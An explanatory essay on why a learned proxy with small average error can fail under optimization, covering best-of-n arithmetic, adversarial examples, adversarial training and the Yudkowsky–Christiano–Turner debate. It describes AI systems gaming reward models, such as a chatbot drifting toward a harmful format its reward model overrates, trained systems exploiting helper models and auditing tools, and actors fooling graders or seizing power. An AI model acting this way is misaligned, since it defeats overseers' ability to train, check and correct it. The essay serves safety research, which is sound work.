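# Why good average-case generalization does not make a learned proxy robust under optimization

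## Average accuracy and what an optimizer asks of a model

A learned proxy is a machine-learning model that developers train on examples to stand in for the true objective, which is what they want but cannot easily write down or measure. A typical example is a chatbot's helpfulness. Nobody has a formula for it, so a company collects people's judgements of sample answers, trains a model to predict those judgements, and then uses the model's score in place of the people. The company may show users the highest-scoring of several answers, or it may adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher in general. Any such process of choosing by score is optimization. A proxy is robust under optimization if the answers the process produces are still good by the true objective.

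Developers mostly check a proxy by measuring its accuracy on examples held out from training. A proxy can be almost perfectly accurate on these examples and still give its highest scores to a few worthless answers. Whether those answers matter depends on how hard someone searches for high scores.

### What a low test error certifies

Machine learning is based on what Hardt (2025) calls "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Developers split their data into a training set and a test set, fit the model to the first, and measure its errors on the second. The trick depends on every example in both sets coming independently from one fixed distribution, meaning one fixed rule for how often each kind of input turns up. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

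Under the i.i.d. assumption, the test set is a random sample of the inputs the model will meet, so the test error estimates the average-case error, the expected error on a fresh draw from the same distribution. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates that about 10,000 test examples are enough to put a classifier's measured error rate within 0.01 of the true rate with 95% confidence. A stricter calculation without large-sample approximations raises the number to roughly 15,000. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many examples.

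These strong guarantees hold for any model, however complex, but only for fresh draws from the same distribution. If the distribution shifts between training and use, nothing follows about the model's performance without a further assumption about how the old and new distributions relate, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* notes among its rules of thumb. The developers must also have chosen the model without consulting the test set. If they try twenty models on one test set and keep the one with the best result, even that small amount of optimization can spoil the measurement, because they may well have kept a lucky model whose measured error is lower than its true error.

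Uniform convergence results in learning theory show that, with high probability, every model in some class has a measured error close to its true error. Each model's error is still an average over inputs, so a model with low true error can have large errors on some inputs.

### The average, the maximum and the selected point

Write V(x) for the true value of an input x, P(x) for the proxy's score, and D for the distribution of the training data. Three different numbers describe how wrong the proxy is:

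- The **average-case error** is the expected size of P(x) − V(x) when x comes from D. Rare inputs hardly count.
- The **worst-case error** is the largest size of P(x) − V(x) anywhere in a stated set of inputs. One bad input settles it, however rare that input is.
- The **error at the selected point** is P(x\*) − V(x\*), where x\* is the input with the highest score among those the optimizer considers.

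A test set estimates average error. A DeepMind research post on testing (2019) likewise notes that the usual practice of training on one set and testing on another reveals average-case performance, while safety also requires acceptable performance in the worst case. For anyone optimizing against a proxy, the error at x\* matters most. It can't exceed the worst-case error over the inputs considered, and may be far smaller, but the average error sets no such limit on it. The optimizer also selects x\* for its high score rather than at random, which makes inputs with overestimated scores more likely to be chosen.

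An error rate also doesn't show where the errors are. *Handling adversarial errors*, an Arbital essay on controlling AI systems, treats this as the root of the difficulty: we can say little about when a learned system will err, so its failures may come at the worst moments.

### Reward models and policies

Reward models are the most important proxies in present-day AI. A reward model is a learned proxy for human judgement that scores a language model's answers, and developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. The language model that produces the answers is called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust the policy step by step so that its answers score higher. Best-of-n is a simpler method that leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n candidate answers to the same question and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so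 a larger n means stronger optimization.

Both methods can carry the answers away from the data on which the reward model learned. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), summarizing their mathematical study of reward learning, give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its reward model learns from examples to score refusals high and harmful answers low. A harmful answer can take many forms, however, and at least one form will be very rare in the training data. Their illustration is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model could give that odd format a high score with almost no effect on its measured error, and a policy in training for reward could then drift toward it. The reward model would be accurate on its own distribution and the chatbot would be harmful. Fluri and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch, regret being the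 true value that is lost by following the proxy instead of the best available choice. (How far a small average error limits regret in general is a matter for formal bounds.)

### A million answers

Suppose, for example, that a question has 1,000,000 possible answers, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy scores all of them correctly except for 100 answers that are worth 0, which it scores at 1.1.

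By ordinary standards, this proxy is very accurate. Its mean absolute error is 100 × 1.1 / 1,000,000, or 0.00011. A developer who tests it on 1,000 random answers has about a 90% chance of finding no faults and measuring an error of exactly zero. The developer would need to test about 30,000 answers to be 95% sure of finding at least one fault. Even then, they would probably find only a few of the 100 faults, and the measured error would still be tiny.

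Best-of-n sampling draws n answers at random and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Because the proxy scores every faulty answer above every sound one, best-of-n selects a faulty answer whenever at least one is among the n.

| Answers considered | Chance that the winner is faulty | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
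| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| All 1,000,000 | 100% | 1.10 | 0 |

Light optimization works very well here. Going from one answer to a hundred nearly doubles the true value, and a hundred is about the best stopping point. Beyond that, the proxy score keeps rising while the true value falls, and a full search returns a worthless answer every time. The proxy and its average error are the same in every row.

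A developer who tests 1,000 random answers and a user who runs best-of-1,000 draw the same kind of sample, and each has a 10% chance of drawing a fault. One fault adds only about 0.001 to the average error in the developer's test, which looks negligible, but best-of-1,000 returns the faulty answer because it has the highest score.

Whether the faults are overestimates or underestimates matters as much as their number. Suppose the 100 faulty answers had been worth 1 and the proxy had scored them −0.1. The average error and the worst-case error would be unchanged, but a full search would do no harm, because it would skip those answers and return one of the many others worth almost 1. Only overestimates that reach the top of the ranking hurt a full search. Capping all scores at 1, on the grounds that 1.1 is an impossible value, would not help, because the faulty answers would then score exactly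 1 and no sound answer could beat them.

The example may overstate the problem, since real faults need not rank at the very top and a real policy may almost never produce them. But it understates the problem in another respect, because best-of-n finds faults only by chance, and someone who can see inside the model can search for them much more effectively.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known demonstration comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input found by searching for a point where a model errs. In the classic form, the search starts from an ordinary picture that the model classifies correctly and looks for a tiny change that makes the model misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call these changes "intentionally worst-case perturbations".

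Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r to the pixels that made the network give x + r the label l. Because solving this exactly is hard, they used a standard optimization routine to trade off the size of the change against the network's error. They found a small change that produced the wrong label for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, they showed randomly chosen pictures that the network classified correctly, each beside a nearly identical copy that it labelled "ostrich".

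Their results on handwritten digits show that a search can find errors that random noise rarely causes. One small network misclassified only 1.54% of the test digits. On a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, searched changes averaging 0.065 were enough to make it misclassify every training digit. In the same network, random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on about 4% of the digits. In another demonstration, accuracy was still 51% under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits. The searched changes therefore caused errors because of their direction rather than their size, and random sampling almost never finds such a direction.

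One might suspect a quirk of a particular network. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Altered digits that they had made to fool a network from one half, once they had enlarged the changes to size 0.1, also fooled a network from the other half 43% of the time. Random noise of that size managed under 3%. (At their original, smaller size the changes transferred much less well, at about 6%.)

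Simpler models failed this way before deep networks did. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when studies of spam filters showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a simple classifier and leave the message readable. Spammers misspelled the words that gave them away and added words typical of legitimate mail. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) used the slope of a classifier's output to guide the search for inputs that would evade it, and tested this against several widely used kinds of model. More recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the same phenomenon in the type of network common in image recognition.

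Szegedy and colleagues found it puzzling that a network could generalize so well and have such errors beside virtually every test image. They tentatively suggested that the bad inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so finely scattered that there is one close to any given image, much as there is a rational number close to any point on a line. The statistician Cosma Shalizi reached a similar conclusion in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. Training rewards good performance on the distribution that generates the images, and that objective does not depend on what happens in the large gaps between them. On this reading, the network is "doing exactly what it's designed to do". This does not explain why the gaps contain errors of this particular kind, a question to which researchers have given several answers.

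Errors on images built to fool a classifier may matter little in a photo-sorting program, but similar errors matter more in AI systems that act on learned judgements of what is good. Zack M. Davis (2024) argues in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a function can be "right virtually all of the time on natural inputs" and still be unsafe as the guide for an enormous search through unnatural ones. No attacker has to be involved, because the search for a high score can itself find inputs that the function wrongly scores highly.

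People who accept all of this still disagree about what it means for learned objectives. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2018 comment, which Davis quotes, that average accuracy gives no protection, because a powerful enough search will find the places where a learned function departs from what its designers meant. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that better training can remove the weakness, given enough data and a large enough model. A third view is that learned values need not withstand hostile search, because a well-designed system would act on its values without searching for the input that scores highest under them.

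## The view that average accuracy gives no protection

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked for two decades on how to control AI that is smarter than people. He and his colleagues there are the best-known holders of the view that good average accuracy says nothing about what happens under a powerful search. They can grant that the developers measured the average correctly. Their argument, put as numbered steps, is this:

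1. A learned objective matches the intended one on ordinary inputs.
2. It differs from the intended one somewhere.
3. A strong optimizer searches where the learned score is high, not where the training data were plentiful.
4. So the optimizer finds the differences.

### Which steps are mathematics

The first premise is empirical, and a test set is the right tool for checking it.

The second is partly mathematical. Two functions can agree on every example in a finite set and disagree on any input outside it, so no amount of agreement proves that the learned objective is right everywhere. Whether a model departs from its target, and by how much, depends on the model. Hardly anyone expects a perfect match for something as complicated as helpfulness.

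The third premise is true by definition for a perfect optimizer, since the training distribution D plays no part in its choice of x\*. Real optimizers are weaker. Best-of-n, for instance, will almost never find an answer that the policy almost never gives. The premise could fail for a real system that searches only briefly, stays close to familiar inputs, or doesn't look for the highest score at all.

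The conclusion also needs something that the premises leave out, since not every error misleads an optimizer. Write e(x) for P(x) − V(x). A bad input b beats a good input g only if

e(b) − e(g) > V(g) − V(b).

If the good answer is worth 0.9 and the bad one 0.1, the proxy must overrate the bad answer by at least 0.8 more than the good one to rank it higher. A proxy whose errors are all small would never make that mistake, however many errors it had. The argument therefore holds only if the optimizer can reach answers that the proxy greatly overrates, and the dispute is mostly about whether such answers remain after training.

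### Yudkowsky's squiggles

In a 2018 comment on a summary of Christiano's research plans, Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in the learned function (quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*). Gradient descent is the standard training method, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. The squiggles are special inputs outside the training data that look typical of that data but break the intended labelling. He cited adversarial examples as evidence that current networks have them.

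In the same comment he argued that a capable AI system subjects itself to powerful optimization, because any output that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random output. A system good at finding such outputs will keep applying its learned judgements to unfamiliar cases.

He also set a deadline. By the time anyone was trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, he predicted, nobody would have a competitive form of supervised learning without squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. Using more computing power, in any amount that is physically realistic, would not remove them. (The better training that Christiano had in mind was adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to make it err.)

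The deadline has arguably arrived. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement for general readers, notes that the leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a person can. Adam Gleave (2025), who heads the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, said in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that testers were still breaking the safeguards of the most advanced models in November 2025. This part of the prediction has held up so far, although a person tricking a chatbot into a forbidden answer only roughly resembles an AI system searching against its own learned objective.

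The claim about computing power has less support. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares how much computing power attackers and defenders of language models need when the attack's success rate is held at 2%. At any one model size the attacker has the advantage, because if the defender doubles the computing power it uses for adversarial training, the attacker can restore the old success rate by less than doubling its own. But larger models shift the balance toward the defender, and if that trend continues, attacking will eventually take more computing power than defending.

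*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models that classify messages as spam. Larger models needed less compute for defense, relative to the compute used in their original training, to bring the success rate of a strong attack below 10%. The number of training examples they needed scaled as model size to the power −0.42, so a model ten times as large needed about 38% as many.

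These results are evidence that computing power helps, but mostly against the attack used in training. In the 2024 experiments, the larger models also resisted the attack when its text was moved slightly within the message, but no model reliably resisted it when the text was at the very beginning. In the 2026 experiments, models of every size missed the 10% target if they had trained against a weaker attack, and even a model that met the target could still let the attack succeed one time in ten. Yudkowsky was also talking about a search more powerful than any the developers could run themselves.

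A reader's reply to *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises a problem that more computing power would not solve. Adversarial training needs a description of what the attacker may do and a correct label for each altered input. Both are easy to provide for small changes to a photograph, since the photograph keeps its old label. But if the "attacker" is a superintelligent system choosing among all possible plans, it may do nearly anything, and people would have to judge outcomes unlike any they have seen, where their own judgement might have squiggles too.

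### One failure in a million

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, has given a related argument that doesn't depend on an optimizer. He was responding to the researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out that image generators draw convincing human faces even though a face is very hard to specify, and suggested that AI might learn human values equally well. Erdil accepts that machine learning can handle complicated functions, but he argues that an average-case guarantee can't bound the damage from rare mistakes. A face generator that fails once in a million pictures is excellent, because a bad picture does almost no harm and the developers can correct the model afterwards. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the same error rate isn't reassuring, and it would be too dangerous to wait for the failure and learn from it.

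Some arithmetic supports his view. A system with a failure rate of one in a million has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million independent decisions, and is practically certain to fail within ten million. Showing that the rate is lower would take more than about three million tests without a failure.

Erdil's argument is strongest as a claim about what developers can learn from tests when the worst cases are rare. An average can cover catastrophes if developers measure errors by the harm they do, since expected harm is itself an average. But if a test never samples the catastrophic case, developers will measure no harm and won't know how much they are missing.

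Ronny Fernandez, who debated this with Erdil, replied that he would be delighted with one bad result in a million, since he had been assuming that most superintelligent systems would aim at a worthless future. His answer seems fair if failures stay as rare in use as they were in testing, but under the third premise, they don't. In the example of the million answers, heavy selection made a rare fault common.

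Erdil doesn't draw MIRI's conclusion. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares make their case to the public. One can accept that average accuracy guarantees little without thinking that disaster is likely.

### Helpers that the main system learns to exploit

FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that, in practice, much of the searching happens during training. Most plans for making an advanced AI system safe rely on a second learned model, a helper, to train the main system or to check it. The reward model is the simplest example. If training rewards the main system for high scores from the helper, the system can succeed by finding inputs that the helper overrates. This takes no intent or sophistication, since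 many algorithms that find adversarial examples are far simpler than the networks they fool.

FAR.AI rated five kinds of plan on the main system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. Ability depends on computing power and knowledge of the helper, which could range from a rough idea of its design to full access to its parameters. Incentive depends mainly on whether the helper's output feeds back into training.

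| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight: AI helps people judge work that they can't judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning: the system copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification: copies of an imitating model work together, and a new model learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
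| Auditing tools: the helper only inspects or tests the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective, as FAR.AI says, but the reasoning is easy to follow. Imitation looks fairly safe because the main system gains nothing by fooling anyone, though it also reaches only about human performance. An auditing tool gives no reward, so the pressure on it is indirect. Some pressure remains because a company whose expensive new model fails an audit will probably adjust the training and try again, and each attempt is another chance to pass by fooling the tool. At the other end of the table, people can correct a reward model during training, but that helps only if they notice the exploit in time and it doesn't fool them too.

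The argument depends on helpers being exploitable, which is an empirical claim. FAR.AI's best guess was that a moderately well-funded attacker could exploit every current machine-learning system that does anything non-trivial, partly because its own researchers had beaten a superhuman Go program. But the essay concedes that more capable models are often more robust, and that many current failures may be plain incompetence that will disappear as systems improve.

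In March 2023 the essay gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that remakes the economy), a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could permanently trick an AI system into giving up 10% more in a trade. On these odds, there was an 80% chance that the helpers used to train the first transformative systems would still be exploitable.

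The 45% figure was based on the expectation that vulnerable systems would by then run much of the economy, which would attract a lot of money to defence, and that AI would do part of the research. The 35% figure was based on the idea that attacks and defences tend to improve together. Human intelligence doesn't make people immune to manipulation either, as cults show. FAR.AI preferred to look for methods that would still work with faulty helpers, because it thought a great deal of research on making the helpers robust had produced only modest progress.

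Gleave has since sounded more hopeful. *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes him as cautiously optimistic and in favour of several layers of defence, so that a single failure need not be fatal. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the host says that Gleave was fairly pessimistic until recently about stopping people from misusing AI, but has changed his mind. Better protection against human misuse is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about helpers, because a main system in training can probe its helper millions of times and, unlike a human user, can't be stopped by an account ban.

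### From squiggles to goals

In 2018 Yudkowsky described errors in a learned function, and by 2025 he and his colleagues were attributing the same weakness to an AI system's own goals. MIRI argues that training leads a system to pursue "unpredictable proxies" of what its developers trained it for, and that those proxies are "brittle in the face of increasing intelligence". It compares them to the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a reliable guide to good nutrition until people became clever enough to invent junk food. MIRI adds that many of the problems won't show up in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on the "first critical try". This is close to Erdil's point about failures that come too late to learn from.

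The second premise looks less secure for language models than the junk food story suggests. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on. This makes it likelier that training can attach their goals to those concepts, though whether it does is an empirical question.

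Carlsmith mainly disagrees with the third. As he reconstructs the book's argument, AI systems will end up with a tangle of strange drives, they will most want a world that is worthless to people, and superintelligent systems will be able to take over and create it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one of these drives to be impossible to satisfy, so the system will always have a reason to seek more. Carlsmith replies that one such drive needn't decide what the system does. Other motives, or the risk of failure, could outweigh it unless taking over had almost no downside.

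He accepts that optimizing slightly wrong values extremely hard over the long term would lead to a roughly worthless world. But he denies that developers need to build anything that optimizes this way, and points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough for real use even though adversarial examples still fool them. He still doesn't find this very reassuring, because he thinks relying on strange drives to keep a smarter-than-human system from seizing power would be extremely dangerous, even if it might work.

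## The view that better training can remove the weakness

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 reply to Yudkowsky from Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to correctly classify every slightly altered copy of a natural image than to correctly classify most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

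If this view is right, adversarial examples result from an engineering shortfall. Resisting them is a harder task than the one the networks were built for, and developers have been using networks that are too small for it and training them on too little data.

In the same exchange, Christiano gave a more than one-in-three chance that AI alignment is a task that scales well, and he thought Yudkowsky gave it less than one in ten. He compared it to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of effort to get working at all. Once it works, its users can keep up with faster computers by choosing larger security parameters. He was happy to accept plenty of tinkering, as long as the work didn't grow in proportion to the cost of the AI and could be done alongside its development.

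### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for the network parameters θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is large when the network gives a low probability to y, the correct label of the input x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a different goal:

minimize over θ the average, for (x, y) drawn from D, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

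Here δ is a change to the image and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel by up to a fixed amount ε. For handwritten digits, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they chose ε = 0.3, so a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 could become anything between 0.2 and 0.8. The formula takes the most damaging version of each image that the attacker can make, but it averages over images that still come from the ordinary distribution.

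Training then goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within its allowed range.
2. Work out, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the network's loss. Shift each pixel a small step in the harmful direction.
3. If a pixel has left its allowed range, put it back at the edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. For the digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01.
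5. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce its loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.
6. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

Steps 2 to 4 are the inner search, which researchers call projected gradient descent (PGD), and step 5 is the outer update. An inner search of 40 steps makes each update take roughly forty times as much computation as usual.

If the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum, Danskin's theorem implies that when step 5 reduces the loss at that point, it also reduces the worst-case loss, even though a different change may be the worst one after the parameters move. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

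The larger worry is that PGD might miss the most damaging change to an image. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they couldn't rule out isolated points with much higher loss.

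### What the training achieved

The strength of the inner search mattered a great deal. The table shows results for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The wide network has ten times as many filters in each layer as the narrow one.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, 20-step PGD |
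|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | Altered in one step | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | Altered by PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | Altered in one step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Networks trained against a one-step attack did better on images altered by that attack than on ordinary ones, but failed completely against PGD. The one-step attack alters images in so few ways that a network can learn to recognize the changes as a special case. A developer who tested only against that attack would have thought the problem was solved.

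The evidence on capacity is more mixed than a quick reading suggests. On the digits, the smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary images, but when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD they gave up and assigned every image to the same class. That fits Christiano's conjecture very well. There is also a geometric reason to expect it: a boundary that separates boxes around the images has to be more complicated than one that separates single points. On CIFAR10, however, the wide network beat the narrow one by 8 percentage points on unaltered images and by only 2 under the strongest attack. Both learned from the same collection of photographs, so this doesn't test what more data would do. (For some simple kinds of data, theorists have since proved that robust classification does need more examples.)

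Adversarial training worked best on the digits. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on unaltered digits and 6.4% after a one-step attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% against the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried.

If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, the network would resist every attack within S, including attacks not yet invented. Training only approaches that guarantee, because the inner search may miss some attacks, and even the digit network still got about one in ten attacked images wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks outside S. The digit network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker could change pixels by more than 0.3. Accuracy has to drop at some point, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

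### Attacks that change the digit

Mądry and colleagues also tested attacks limited by the total size of the change (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes) rather than by the change to each pixel. A limit of 4 is enough to turn 16 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white. The adversarially trained network resisted these attacks fairly well until the limit reached about 4.

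By then the successful attacks no longer looked like noise. Davis describes how the search erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. Mądry and colleagues thought people would misread such digits too. If a person also sees the altered 8 as a 3, it is hard to say the network has made a mistake.

Davis takes this as an example of what success would look like. The smallest change to an input that alters a robust classifier's label should also alter the label a person would give. A program can search for inputs that raise a network's loss, but it can't determine which are adversarial examples, because that depends on whether a person would still give the original label.

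The digit result is less impressive for two reasons. First, as Davis notes, attacks that don't use gradients, or that use more than the first derivative, can still fool networks trained this way, and some of the altered digits still contain meaningless specks. Second, the network became robust through a trick that suits digits, which are almost entirely black and white, but wouldn't help much with colour photographs. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that those 3 ignored every pixel darker than some cutoff. This may also have made the network seem more robust in testing than it was, since a gradient search gets no guidance from pixels that the network ignores.

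### Davis's reading of the evidence

In 2024, six years after the exchange, Davis cautiously judged that the evidence favoured Christiano. Davis gave most weight to later experiments in which attacks on adversarially trained image models also changed what people said they saw. On this reading, adversarial examples come mostly from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and from non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right label on ordinary images but that a small change can reverse. Better methods, perhaps with much more computing power, could then deal with them without abandoning neural networks. Davis called this an inexpert view and said it might still be too early to tell.

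Work on language models supports the idea that capacity helps most when combined with adversarial training. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) reports that robustness improves clearly with size in adversarially trained models, but only a little in models trained only on ordinary data. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a FAR.AI talk, describes a simple method in which the researchers repeatedly attacked the model, added the attacked examples to the training data, and retrained it. They had to mix in ordinary examples to keep the model from forgetting its original task.

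The history of work on image classifiers gives reason to doubt that better training can remove the weakness. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, quoted in Willison (2024), pointed out that image classification has a very simple objective and that finding the bugs was "essentially trivial" in principle. Researchers still had a very hard time building defences that worked. Chatbots look harder to defend, because there are so many ways to rephrase a forbidden question.

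### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a reader and computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, told Davis that adversarial training needs a description of the allowed attacks (S in the formula) and correct labels for the results (y). The developer has to supply both before training starts.

With human values, neither is available. S would have to include nearly everything, and the correct label for an altered plan is its true value, which the developers couldn't write down. They can't reuse the original plan's label either, since a small change may make a plan much worse. Another commenter doubted that a smooth boundary separates, say, profitable business plans from unprofitable ones. One reply was that some function from plans to profits still exists, and that the difficulty lies in the tools for learning it. The commenter answered that a tiny change to a plan can sometimes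 lead to a completely different outcome, which matters once an adversary is choosing the plan.

Dai considered asking people to label arbitrary situations during training. He thought this would be slow and expensive because current methods need so many examples, and he also worried about people's own judgement. He would rather understand how philosophical reasoning works and use that to correct human values and extend them to new cases. Nobody knows how to do this, and one commenter doubted that it is possible.

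He also suspected that adversarial training does not fix the underlying fault in image networks. They rely too much on fine detail, and they answer confidently even when the detail points to one class and the overall shape to another. In his view, training against particular attacks only teaches a network to discount particular details. The digit network's brightness cutoff looks like an example of this.

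A commenter answered that the reliance on detail fades in larger models. One very large image model relied on shape rather than texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Dai asked whether this came from size or from researchers deliberately working on it, and pointed out that a fix that arrives ten years after the first transformative AI may be too late. The commenter agreed that the larger models still have adversarial examples, which only look less strange.

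The same commenter offered a calculation that supports Christiano's side. A child who saw 60 pictures a second for 12 hours a day would see about 9.5 billion in ten years, nearly a thousand times the 10 million in a standard collection of training images. Most of the child's pictures would be almost identical to the one before, so the real gap is smaller, but image networks may well have been short of data.

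### Who labels the strange inputs?

In comments from 2018, Christiano gave a partial answer to the problem of attacks and labels. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a system trained on normal inputs and then put through a powerful search would probably fail. He proposed training on the strange inputs that the system itself produces, and continuing as they change. The optimizer then supplies the attacks, so nobody has to describe S in advance. An overseer, made up of people working with AI assistants, provides the labels.

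This works only if the system's mistakes are recoverable, so that the overseer can label them and training can continue. For irrecoverable mistakes, Christiano wanted a narrower target than a perfect match with human values: the system would only have to stay well clear of irreversible harm, and could be very conservative about it. Another participant in the discussion doubted that avoiding such harm can be separated from the rest of the problem. If an AI is helping with something as large as preventing nuclear war, many small decisions could go wrong in the same way at once, so avoiding catastrophe becomes part of all its reasoning.

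Christiano proposed finding rare catastrophic behaviour before it happened by asking the overseer, roughly, to look for an input on which the current system would behave badly. The overseer would do this repeatedly during training, so doing it badly would lower its average score. Good average performance at searching would then give some protection against the worst case. He said that the literal request wouldn't work and that finding a workable version was an important research goal.

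Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), the summary that Christiano and Yudkowsky were commenting on, puts worst-case guarantees first among the open problems in Christiano's plan. Christiano was optimistic that researchers would solve these problems well enough, but he didn't think he had already solved them. He also thought the hard part was showing that the overseer's job isn't too difficult. If developers could take a capable enough overseer for granted, he wrote, adversarial training would probably work fine. His view is therefore closer to Dai's than the argument about network size suggests, since both think a great deal depends on whether anyone can judge the strange inputs correctly.

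## The view that learned values need not withstand hostile search

If nobody can judge every strange input correctly, developers could try to build AI systems that don't go looking for such inputs. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued for this in a series of essays in 2022, one of them written with Garrett Baker. Turner was very pessimistic about making a learned judge robust, but he thought the need for one comes from a particular way of designing AI systems, which developers should give up.

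### Turner's argument against graders

The design has two parts: an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. The grader may be a learned model, a group of people or a mathematical formula. Turner calls the arrangement grader optimization when a high score is the main or only thing the actor pursues. His argument goes like this:

1. The actor looks for the plan with the highest score.
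2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and some of them would score highly for reasons unrelated to the intended goal.
3. Such a plan serves the actor's purpose at least as well as an honest one, so a more capable actor will be better at finding it.
4. Nobody can build a grader that scores all of these plans correctly.
5. A capable enough actor will therefore fool the grader.

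The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. He thinks that once the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it, the grader can't stay ahead merely because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. He imagines a panel of people who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some possible sequence of actions would probably impair the panel's thinking and make them write down an enormous number.

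Turner expects the same trouble with very simple goals, such as planting flowers or petting dogs, if a superintelligent actor can choose among all the things it might do in the real world. Simple goals should be much easier if the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, so he concludes that the design is at fault. He allows an exception for a grader that only approves a short list of plans written in advance, which gives the actor nothing to exploit. But that system can't come up with a good plan its designers hadn't thought of.

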